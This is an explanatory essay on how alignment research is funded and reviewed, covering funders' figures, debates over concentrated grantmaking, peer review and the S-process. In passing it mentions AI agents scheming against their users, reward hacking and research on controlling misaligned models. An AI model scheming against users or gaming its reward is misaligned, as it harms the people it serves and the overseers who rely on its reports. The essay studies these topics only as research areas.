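# How funding and peer review shape which alignment research gets done

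## Who pays for alignment research

Philanthropists, the companies that build AI, and governments pay for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and to detect when they do not. Some researchers study a model's internal computations for signs of hidden aims. Others look for ways to supervise models that are more capable than their supervisors.

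Philanthropists mostly fund work outside AI companies, supporting nonprofit research groups, academics, people changing careers, and the courses that train them. Companies mainly pay their own staff, but also give outside researchers some money and computing. Governments fund university and nonprofit projects through programmes with fixed calls for proposals, and a few employ researchers directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, says in *The Alignment Project* that it has recruited over 100 technical staff.

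A grant is money that a funder gives for a stated purpose without asking for repayment or a share of profits. Some funders publish a request for proposals (RFP), a public call for applications on topics they have named. Others take no applications and look for projects themselves. In peer review, other researchers in the area assess a proposal or paper, usually by giving it scores, which are then averaged or discussed by a panel. In staff-led grantmaking, the funder's own employees find, investigate and approve grants without an outside panel. The largest philanthropic funder in the field mainly uses staff-led grantmaking.

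Few funders report what they give to alignment research alone. Most report funding for AI safety, a wider category that also includes evaluations of what models can do, security, policy work and the training of new researchers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field. They argue for counting any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include work on bias and privacy. Many researchers and organisations in the field reserve the label for work on catastrophic risks from future systems, and most of the funders below tend to do the same. A total for AI safety funding therefore leaves out a good deal of research that Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count, and much of what it covers is not alignment research.

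### Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, which has the longest record, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving to reflect its growing work for donors other than Good Ventures. It began funding work on AI risk in 2015, when few other philanthropists were paying attention, its chief executive recalls in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). The early grants went largely to training programmes and young research centres. In 2019, it gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students ran as a side project. That programme became MATS, which started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and now trains around 100 people in each of several cohorts a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025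 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Growth was uneven. Berger thought the organisation had spent too slowly on technical safety research in 2024. The reasons were trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. Berger also thought the organisation had been slow to notice that better AI models were making experiments more informative. It then requested proposals for at least $40 million of technical work. According to the Coefficient Giving letter, the organisation made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, worth a total of $157 million, up from $46 million the year before.

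Coefficient Giving seems to have been surprised by how much its own AI funding grew in 2026. Its March letter warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By September it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training researchers and starting organisations), and had committed $352 million of that in August alone. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the source of these figures, gives two main reasons for the urgency: powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and a wave of new donors may soon need organisations able to use their money. The largest single grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling models that may be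 misaligned, is expected to receive more than $70 million over two years.

Other funders have grown too, and several are new. The table uses figures from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of 1 November. Manifund is a small nonprofit that runs an open grants platform and tracks the other funders. The figures cover AI safety funding, broadly defined, and many are best guesses from public information.

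| Funder | 2025 giving | Expected 2026 giving | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Funder's stated plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Funder's target, from a page it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit the funder has set |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Funder's stated plan |
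| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Main round only; smaller rounds pending |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Funder's forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m (estimate) | $40m | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11m | Estimate, extrapolated from giving to 1 November |
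| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10m | Estimate, from a pledge of €50m over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Estimate, extrapolated from giving to 1 November |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2m | $4m | Money its predecessor had left on closing |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums count some dollars twice because funders give to one another. For example, Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which now makes grants of its own. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the broad picture. For comparison, its database lists $3.5 billion in AI safety grants since 2007.

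The 2026 column is less certain than the 2025 one because much of it is planned funding. In June, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". That category also includes biological and cyber defence, and by November the foundation had not published a list of recipients. Planned funding in this field sometimes never arrives. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money seems not to have materialised.

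These organisations distribute money in different ways. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money through recommendations. Astralis pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, and concentrates on Europe and Asia. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and, since 2026, from Moskovitz. Lightcone Commons, which launched in July, runs a similar process for several donors at once. BlueDot Impact began as a training organisation and specialises in quick, small awards. By November it had made 1,276 awards for work on AI safety and biosecurity, averaging about $7,000 each. Together they came to $9.15 million, less than a seventeenth of the Resolution grant.

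### AI companies

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all employ alignment researchers, and their spending may well be the largest source of money for the field. Outsiders cannot check this, because there is no public figure for what any of them spends on alignment. Even the companies' own figures would depend on accounting choices, because the same engineers and computing can serve both safety experiments and products, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions better is useful for both.

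Companies' funding for outsiders is easier to trace. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, set up an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with somewhat more than $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients that shared over $5 million. Only some of this money went to alignment research, such as a grant to Apollo Research, a nonprofit, to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming against their users. The California Institute of Technology, by contrast, received money to detect biological threats using AI. The Forum announced its latest recipients in December 2025 and appears to be winding the fund down. Mercor, a company that supplies human experts for AI training, committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026. OpenAI has given £5.6 million to a British government fund, described below. Together these cash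 sums total over $20 million across three years.

The largest company pledge came in October 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing "valued at $250 million" to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company will deliver $50 million a year for five years to support academic labs. Computing matters a great deal to university groups, which rarely have enough to experiment on large models. But it can't pay salaries, and its dollar value depends on the price Nvidia sets for its own product, so adding the pledge to cash grants would exaggerate what researchers receive.

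The OpenAI Foundation is legally a philanthropy, and the table lists it as one, but its wealth is a stake in an AI company. Counting its expected $250 million as company money would make the disclosed company total more than ten times larger.

### Governments

Britain has the most developed set of programmes. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about $36 million at the exchange rate at launch, less than a quarter of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and supported 60 projects in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

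The fund's money comes from both governments and private backers. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and several other private backers, alongside British and Australian public bodies and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is also a backer. Only OpenAI's share, £5.6 million, is public, so it is unclear how much British, Canadian or Australian taxpayers contributed. The fund's future is also uncertain. In February, the UK AI Security Institute promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, it had closed applications and described a similar programme that year as unlikely, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

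The institute has run two smaller schemes. Its Challenge Fund, worth £5 million according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, offers up to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security, including misuse and cyber-attacks. For its first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, the institute chose 20 projects on the wider social and economic risks of AI; the scheme has closed to applicants, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. Alignment is at most a minor part of both. In 2024 a separate British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), announced a larger programme called Safeguarded AI. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts it at £59 million ($79 million), nearly four times the Alignment Project's starting budget.

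The main American programme, AI Forge, is younger and has a military purpose. It is a joint venture of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), run with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which announced the research agenda on 1 June, justifies the programme by arguing that private industry neglects problems that matter for national security but have no immediate commercial use. The programme supports university research on interpretability (making a model's behaviour and decisions understandable to people), control (setting provable limits on what a model can do), and resistance to deliberate attack. The first two overlap heavily with alignment research, although the sponsors describe the goal as AI that is reliable enough for soldiers and intelligence officers to use. NSF's *AI Forge* page says the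 programme is also meant to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies.

DARPA has published the size of individual AI Forge awards but not the programme's total budget. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a letter to universities, the DARPA programme manager described projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year (Marge, 2026). The first call capped awards at $1.5 million, including overheads but not computing, according to *About AI Forge*, the site of GovSignals, the contractor that runs the programme's platform. In August 2026 the site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. A second call, with awards of about the same size, had a deadline of 6 November, and further calls should follow roughly every six months. Only American universities and military academies may apply, and project leaders must be citizens or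 permanent residents. One-year awards on these terms favour established laboratories over someone who wants to spend five years on an unproven idea.

### Why totals disagree

Published totals for the same funder in the same year can differ by a factor of ten or more without anyone having made a mistake. Open Philanthropy's giving in 2024 is a good case:

| Figure for 2024 | Who counted | What the figure covers |
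|---|---|---|
| About $12m | Transformer | Technical alignment and oversight projects |
| $28m | *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* | AI grants in the public database, without policy, for part of the year |
| About $50m, later $46m | The funder | Technical AI safety research |
| $168m | The funder | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |

The $28 million figure is an outsider's count, published in a forum post titled *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. The author downloaded the funder's public list of grants, kept those under the heading of risks from advanced AI, removed policy grants, and sorted the rest, mostly by their titles. The author spent a few hours on it and expected some errors. More importantly, the count was made before the end of 2024. The post gives one of its 2024 figures as a projection for the full year, and the gap between that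 projection and the grants already on the list suggests a count from around October. The count therefore leaves out grants from the last months of the year and any that the funder had made but not yet published.

In March 2025, looking back over the whole year, Berger put technical research at roughly $50 million. A year later the same organisation put what looks like the same category at $46 million, a small revision of the kind that happens when staff reclassify or re-date grants. So most of the difference between $28 million and about $50 million probably reflects timing and gaps in the public list. The list remains incomplete. Berger warned that it generally left out money the organisation directed on behalf of donors other than Good Ventures, and Manifund notes that even the $160 million for Resolution does not appear in it.

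The step from about $50 million to $168 million has a different cause. Coefficient Giving reached the larger figure in September 2026 by counting security work and fieldbuilding as well as technical research. That figure is useful for estimating how many people will be able to work on AI safety in a few years, since training programmes supply the researchers, but it is far too high as a measure of spending on alignment research in 2024. Transformer, a news outlet funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, counted only projects on alignment and oversight and arrived at about $12 million.

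Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 also depends on what is counted. It is $157 million for technical research alone and $351 million with security and fieldbuilding included. It is $409 million in Manifund's table, which adds up two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists, one of them for global catastrophic risks in general. Totals also depend on when a grant is counted, because funders often report commitments, which can cover several years of work. Inside Philanthropy, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

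Differences in what the figures include distort growth rates most. On the largest funder's own consistent series, which counts security and fieldbuilding in both years, its support increases about sixfold from 2024 to 2026. Comparing the $28 million for 2024 with the $1 billion for 2026 would give an increase of about 36-fold.

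## Four views on who should choose the research

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the philanthropic money that Manifund expects AI safety to receive in 2026, so its staff have a large say in what researchers outside AI companies study. Some people think well-informed specialists should choose the research, roughly as they do now. Others want many more funders. A third view is that scientists outside the field's social circle should check the work, and a fourth is that the field is short of people, so replacing the funders would change little. The same person or organization can hold several of these views. Coefficient Giving, for example, defends its specialists' discretion and also says it has too few specialists.

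### Informed specialists should have wide discretion

Holden Karnofsky made this case in 2016, in an essay on "hits-based giving" for Open Philanthropy, which later became Coefficient Giving. The essay is about philanthropy in general and mentions AI only in passing. The argument runs:

1. A funder should maximise expected value: the good that each possible outcome would do, multiplied by its probability and added up.
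2. A few enormous successes, or "hits", probably account for most of the good that philanthropy does.
3. Before they succeed, such projects tend to lack strong evidence and expert agreement, and often look strange to outsiders.
4. A large group that has to compromise will usually settle on something defensible and pass over the strange idea.
5. Someone who knows a field deeply can sometimes recognise a good idea before most people accept it.

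*Conclusion:* funders should give well-informed individuals wide discretion, and accept that many of their grants will fail.

A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths has the same expected value as a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, because 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. A funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the safe one. Karnofsky was open to projects more than 90% likely to fail.

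Karnofsky cited historical examples as evidence that hits matter. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. Anyone can collect successes after the fact, and Karnofsky acknowledged this problem in a footnote. He argued that the examples come from a short list of prominent philanthropists, so they are not a few lucky cases out of thousands. That helps a little, but it doesn't show how many failures the same people funded or whether a committee would have rejected the successful projects.

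Even if hits dominate, individuals don't have to be the ones who pick them, because a panel can also take risks if its members agree to. The case against panels depends on the claim that compromise removes unusual ideas, and the evidence for that is thin. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, an updated version of the essay, offers the analogy that if committees of seasoned professionals launched every startup, there would be many solid businesses and few breakthroughs. Karnofsky also thought hits were probably hard to predict. The harder they are to predict, the less a specialist's knowledge helps, and the stronger the case for letting many people follow different hunches. Karnofsky preferred a world where individuals pursue ideas that excite them to one where people first reach consensus, which sounds more like a field with many funders than a field with one very large one.

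Karnofsky expected critics to complain of an echo chamber and partly agreed with them. Many of the organisation's staff had close friends in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to wherever it does the most good, and some of those friends gave advice or sought grants. Staff were supposed to disclose such connections to decision-makers, look for the best counter-arguments and consult colleagues who had no conflict of interest. But Karnofsky thought the organisation would miss some of its best grants if it shut out friends' ideas, and he did not expect to be able to justify every decision fully in writing. Since August 2017 the organisation has not written publicly about its personal relationships with partner organisations, so outsiders cannot check how it handles them.

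The updated version is somewhat more cautious. It says the staff's estimates are probably too optimistic, which can be a practical reason to choose safer grants, and it describes how investigators record and track forecasts. Even so, staff discretion has grown. In 2016, both Karnofsky and Cari Tuna had to sign off on each grant. By 2026, according to Coefficient Giving, a typical AI or biosecurity grant needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator.

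Coefficient Giving writes at greatest length about its successes in protein design, housing policy and farm animal welfare. In alignment, the closest it has to a major success is the MATS training programme. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years making AI grants at Coefficient Giving, cites MATS's own figure in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. The first small grant to MATS looks excellent as a way to enlarge the field, but it is much harder to say whether the research that followed is better than what a panel would have chosen. Hazell adds that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe, so outsiders have little to check.

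### Money and judgement should be spread

People inside the field usually express this as a worry about dependence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2025) sets out much of the argument, and the founders of several new funding schemes share parts of it:

1. Most independent alignment groups rely on a small set of funders, and above all on one.
2. Those funders and the researchers they support share friends, workplaces and assumptions.
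3. People who share assumptions tend to overlook the same good projects and make the same mistakes.
4. A project outside the main funders' networks has few other places to ask for money.

*Conclusion:* more donors, relying on more independent judges, should choose.

The ties are easy to document. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has hired people from both Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, an 80,000 Hours career guide that encourages readers to become grantmakers, discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the author's former employer. Transformer published its criticism despite having the same main funder.

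It is harder to show that these ties have changed the research. Transformer's example is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge misguided and blames it on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. But a topic can also become popular because it looks promising, and students and academics had their own reasons to join in. Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its work in the area the same week the article appeared, so not everyone shared the enthusiasm.

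It is also unclear whether the concentration of funding narrowed the field. Transformer acknowledges that effective altruists dominate AI safety funding partly because they took the problem seriously so early. American federal agencies had little interest in alignment. Without those few like-minded donors, the field might have been smaller and no more varied.

Several funders are trying to spread decisions among more people. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund began to offer some money as matching pledges, which pay out when other donors also give. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives the independence of recipients as one of the aims. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a planned public database of projects, intended mainly to help small projects and independent researchers, who often fall below the big funders' thresholds or outside their networks.

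Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes the most ambitious attempt. The platform uses an evaluator pool, in which chosen individuals recommend grants separately and donors decide how much weight to give each of them. No evaluator or donor can block a grant that another donor wants to make. Jaan Tallinn has used a similar process at the Survival and Flourishing Fund to make grants ranging from AI safety research to a campaign for the legal rights of rivers. But Habryka selects the evaluators himself, apart from any that donors bring with them, and one of the biggest donors in the first round was Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main backer. The platform could help researchers who have fallen out of favour with Coefficient Giving's staff get a fresh hearing, but it would do much less for those worried about depending on Moskovitz.

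Critics in AI ethics and science studies have a different complaint. They object to what the funders have in common, however many of them there are:

1. Choosing safety projects requires a decision about which harms matter most.
2. The main safety funders and researchers share one answer, catastrophic risk from future AI, which they took largely from effective altruism and related movements.
3. That answer pushes aside harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, and puts off researchers who do not accept it.
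4. Companies and governments act on the resulting research, so the choice affects many people who had no part in it.

*Conclusion:* people with other views of harm, and the wider public, should have a say.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace how the shared answer spreads through career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) is much harsher. It cites Gebru and Torres, who link the field's intellectual roots to a second wave of eugenics through transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and three related ideologies. It argues that a field with that ancestry will predictably not treat anti-Black racism as catastrophic enough to address. Even if the history is right, ancestry is weak evidence about why a funder turned down a particular project. Rejected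 applications, and the reasons for rejecting them, would be stronger evidence. The paper is more convincing when it points to the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, because these apply the field's idea of catastrophe to decisions that affect everyone.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, make a milder case. They worry that a focus on human extinction excludes people who care about safety for other reasons. In a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, they found many on practical problems, and the largest group concerned noisy or unusual data. So the few funders have not narrowed everything that researchers call AI safety. But the review doesn't show what those funders choose, because it recorded where authors worked, not who paid them. It also stopped in November 2023 and left out forum posts and most preprints, where much of the work those funders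 support appears.

Shared motives also don't necessarily lead to narrow research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to philosophers worried about extinction, and then to a research agenda of five technical problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Reward hacking is a nuisance in today's products and could also lead to disaster.

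A funder could answer the ethics critique by saying that it never promised to cover every harm, only those it thinks important and neglected. The broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend gives some reason to reject that answer when the funder calls its programme "AI safety". Either way, the two complaints need different remedies. Ten new donors who all worried mainly about catastrophe would greatly reduce dependence on one donor but would not address the ethics critique.

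### Alignment needs ordinary scientific review

Two recent projects start from the worry that alignment researchers mostly check one another's work informally. One is a proposed code of research standards, by Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. The other is a planned peer-reviewed journal, whose founders describe their reasons and policies in a series of posts called *An Alignment Journal*. Together they give this argument:

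1. Alignment researchers often make claims about what an AI system will not do, and a false claim of that kind could be disastrous.
2. The worse and less reversible the possible harm, the stronger the evidence a claim needs.
3. Informal checking is uneven. A few popular papers and posts get close scrutiny, and most get little.
4. Independent reviewers who receive pay or credit for the work would check it more consistently.

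*Conclusion:* independent experts should review alignment research before funders, developers and governments rely on it.

This view is mainly about finished papers, but it matters for grants too, because funders judge applicants partly by their past publications. Navaie also wants funders, journals and laboratories to use the code's scoring rubric.

Navaie's evidence comes from a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of such papers that do is 0 to 27.8%. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations in some substance. The sample is tiny, and Navaie coded it alone. The measure is also harsh, because other teams usually replicate a result after publication, when the paper can no longer cite them. The study has no comparison group of ordinary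 machine-learning papers, so it is hard to tell whether alignment is unusual. Peer review would not automatically provide the missing checks, since reviewers normally read a paper without rerunning its experiments.

The complaint about friends and votes concerns LessWrong, a forum for the rationalist community, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Many alignment researchers publish on one or the other. Even people who work in alignment must win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum. In *Publish or perish* (2023), David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, urged researchers to make their work readable to academics. When he asked people outside academia why they did not publish in the usual places, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

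Some people defended the forums in reply to Krueger. A former neuroscientist argued in the comments on *Publish or perish* that journal reviewers discuss a paper in private, while forum readers discuss it in public and much faster. Speed matters to people who expect powerful AI within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. The new journal is partly meant to answer this objection, and its founders promise rapid review by paid reviewers, who will also write a summary of each paper, according to *An Alignment Journal*.

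Other alignment researchers have the opposite complaint, that academic reviewers dismiss good work because it seems speculative. Many academics were hostile to the field. Krueger says that until quite recently most wrote alignment off as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Even sympathetic reviewers may be wary. When discussing whether the new journal should take philosophical papers, Riedel warned that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us". A young journal that needs respect from established scientists has a reason to reject the most speculative papers, however good they are.

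Attitudes towards at least some alignment research have changed. *You should go to ML conferences* (2024) classed about a third of the best-paper awards at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as relevant to safety or alignment. But the awards don't show what reviewers rejected, and a paper with clear experiments on existing models can win one while theoretical work on future systems is still hard to publish.

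### Money is no longer the main limit

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years. Very few people can find and vet projects for them. Hazell makes nearly the same case. With two further shortages added, of capable people and of access to the strongest models, the argument is:

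1. Funders have, or soon will have, more money than they can place well.
2. Finding, checking and improving projects takes skilled staff, and very few people do this work.
3. Good founders and researchers are scarce as well.
4. Researchers outside the AI companies often lack the access to advanced models that they need.
5. New funders would run into the same shortages.

*Conclusion:* changing who controls the money would change little until those shortages ease.

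Muehlhauser and Hazell do not draw this conclusion, since they are mostly encouraging people to apply for grantmaking jobs. The conclusion depends on the claim about new funders, which has some support. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that makes grants and does research, said on its *Grantmaking* page that it would consider only researchers nominated by trusted experts, because it had too little capacity to evaluate more. But its grant money came from Open Philanthropy, so it is not a very independent example.

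Hazell guesses, with low confidence and after 20 minutes of estimating, that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. At Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund fail or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that staff capacity had held back its technical work, but was also surprised by how few excellent proposals were ready to fund. If that still holds, extra staff would have to help create projects, which takes far longer per dollar than choosing among applications. Muehlhauser's teams have shifted toward creating projects.

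Model access is a separate problem. Krueger says many researchers feel they must join a company to study the most advanced models. But some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics, so changing jobs may help less than people expect.

Some readers of Muehlhauser's post were unconvinced. Marcus Abramovitch calculated that there were 28 people working on AI safety for each grantmaker (roughly 1,400 to about 50), which did not seem an impossible load. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the people who matter are those who could enter the field with funding. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that could use an extra $10 million. He wondered why Coefficient Giving couldn't match the fund's temporary evaluators, who direct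 millions of dollars after a month or two of work.

Muehlhauser gave several reasons why good organisations can still lack money. Some fall below Coefficient Giving's bar for further funding, and some are waiting for staff to review them. Others want more varied funders, but money from elsewhere is scarcer. That last reason weakens the claim that money no longer matters, because a group that Coefficient Giving rejects, or that wants to be independent of it, still struggles to raise money for a salary even if Coefficient Giving has more money than it can spend.

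Part of the staff shortage also comes from how Coefficient Giving works. A commenter, Buhl, asked why it did not investigate each grant less thoroughly, and Hazell answered that funders were already investigating less thoroughly than a year earlier. Another reader suggested part-time outside reviewers, the usual remedy in other fields. Either change would let the same staff handle more applications, at some risk of worse decisions. Bad grants can do harm, and one commenter thought the funder's old grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. But if outside reviewers judged nearly as well as full-time specialists, the shortage would largely result from leaving the choice to staff.

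### What evidence could settle

Some of this is a dispute about values. No study can decide how much discrimination today should count against a catastrophe that may never happen. But much of the disagreement turns on questions of fact:

1. Do a few alignment grants produce most of the useful results, and can specialists pick them out in advance better than a panel or a random draw? Coefficient Giving's forecasts, compared with what happened, would be a start.
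2. When different funders judge the same applications separately, how often do they choose the same ones? If they nearly always agree, new funders add money but little new judgement.
3. What happens to the projects that the largest funder rejects? Dependence on it matters less if the good ones usually find money elsewhere.
4. Do research groups change topics when they change funders, and does the field's range of topics shrink as one donor's share grows?
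5. Would people from outside the field, given the same budget and information, divide it differently between present and future harms?
6. How often do independent teams overturn alignment results that had only informal checks, compared with results that passed formal review?
7. Do academic reviewers score speculative alignment work lower than equally careful work on familiar topics?
8. When a funder hires more staff, or spends fewer hours on each application, do more or fewer of its grants succeed?
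9. Do outside researchers choose different problems, or get further with them, once companies give them deeper access to their models?

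## How grant applications in alignment are judged

Most AI safety money does not go through open applications. Only six of the 13 funders Manifund tracks take general applications, and those six expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the expected total for all 13. Outsiders can apply for more than that, because Coefficient Giving and a few others also publish calls on particular topics. But someone whose idea fits no current call has to find a small funder or get the attention of a large funder's staff.

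### Staff-led grantmaking

Coefficient Giving can make decisions very fast because a typical grant needs only one approval besides the investigator's. It has also dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its bar. It approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, 12 days after their first conversation, for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. This case may not be typical, since Coefficient Giving chose it to illustrate its speed and few applicants have a Fields Medal. For its open calls on training programmes and events, the funder promises a decision within three months.

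Staff often influence a plan before they approve it. They encourage strong grantees to ask for more money, for instance to buy computing power or pay higher salaries. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, got a $68 million renewal over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. A panel that scores finished proposals can't easily influence plans this way. But an investigator who helped enlarge a plan may find it harder to turn down.

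In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a standing call for people who want to start AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. An automatic filter removes submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or look AI-written. Staff expect to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, so they can concentrate on their most important bets. Many of their grants are public, but a list of grants doesn't include the proposals they turned down.

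Some other staff-led funders are harder to approach. Macroscopic accepts proposals by email but does not answer most of them, and Astralis takes no unsolicited requests. Both can be more open when they want proposals on a topic. In autumn 2026 they ran a $10 million call on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* named six advisers, asked for less than an hour's work on the first application, and promised a final decision within eight weeks.

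### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". The fund's rules for 2026 and its description of an earlier round give roughly these steps:

1. An applicant fills in a form that also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant, a faster award outside the main round. Around 40 "speculators" can each approve these awards from a personal budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000.
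2. Any proposal that wins a Speculation Grant in time enters the round. A recommender, one of the part-time evaluators who judge the round, can add a proposal that did not win one, but this is rare.
3. The recommenders skim the proposals and look closely at some of them. For each of these, they draw a curve showing how much good an extra dollar would do, depending on how much money the project already has.
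4. They vote on which proposals to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting.
5. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much money they would entrust to each.
6. Software turns the curves into grant sizes, and the funders can make final adjustments.

A round takes six to eight months. At the end, the fund publishes the recipients and the amounts.

An evaluator can use the curves to divide money without naming any grant size. Suppose an evaluator controls $60,000 and likes two projects, X and Y, which receive x and y thousand dollars. The evaluator values the next $1,000 to X at 10 − 0.1x and the next $1,000 to Y at 6 − 0.1y.

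X gets all the money at first, because its first $1,000 is worth about 10 and Y's only about 6. By the time X has $40,000, the next $1,000 to it is worth 6 as well. From then on the two projects are equally good, so they share the remaining $20,000 equally. The same answer comes from solving two equations:

- 10 − 0.1x = 6 − 0.1y (the next $1,000 is worth the same in both places)
- x + y = 60 (the evaluator spends the whole budget)

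The solution is x = 50 and y = 10, so X receives $50,000 and Y receives $10,000. The next $1,000 would then be worth 5 to either project. By the evaluator's own estimates, no other split has a higher total value than this one's 430. The total would be 420 if X got everything and 390 if each got $30,000.

When more than one evaluator likes a project, the software also has to split the cost between them. *Lightcone Commons* explains that Oliver Habryka's platform, which uses nearly the same method, splits it in proportion to their budgets. Suppose Ann would fund a project up to $100,000 and Ben up to $150,000, and Ben's budget is three times Ann's. Ann pays $25,000 of the first $100,000 and Ben pays $75,000. Ben then pays the last $50,000 alone.

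The S-process works very differently from averaging scores. If one reviewer gives a project 9 out of 10 and four others give it 2, the average is 3.4 and the project fails. In the S-process, the four spend their money elsewhere, and the fifth can still fund it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes the process as intended to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that excite everyone. A project that all five reviewers rate 6 might pass comfortably on an average but get nothing in the S-process, because each reviewer runs out of money on projects they like better.

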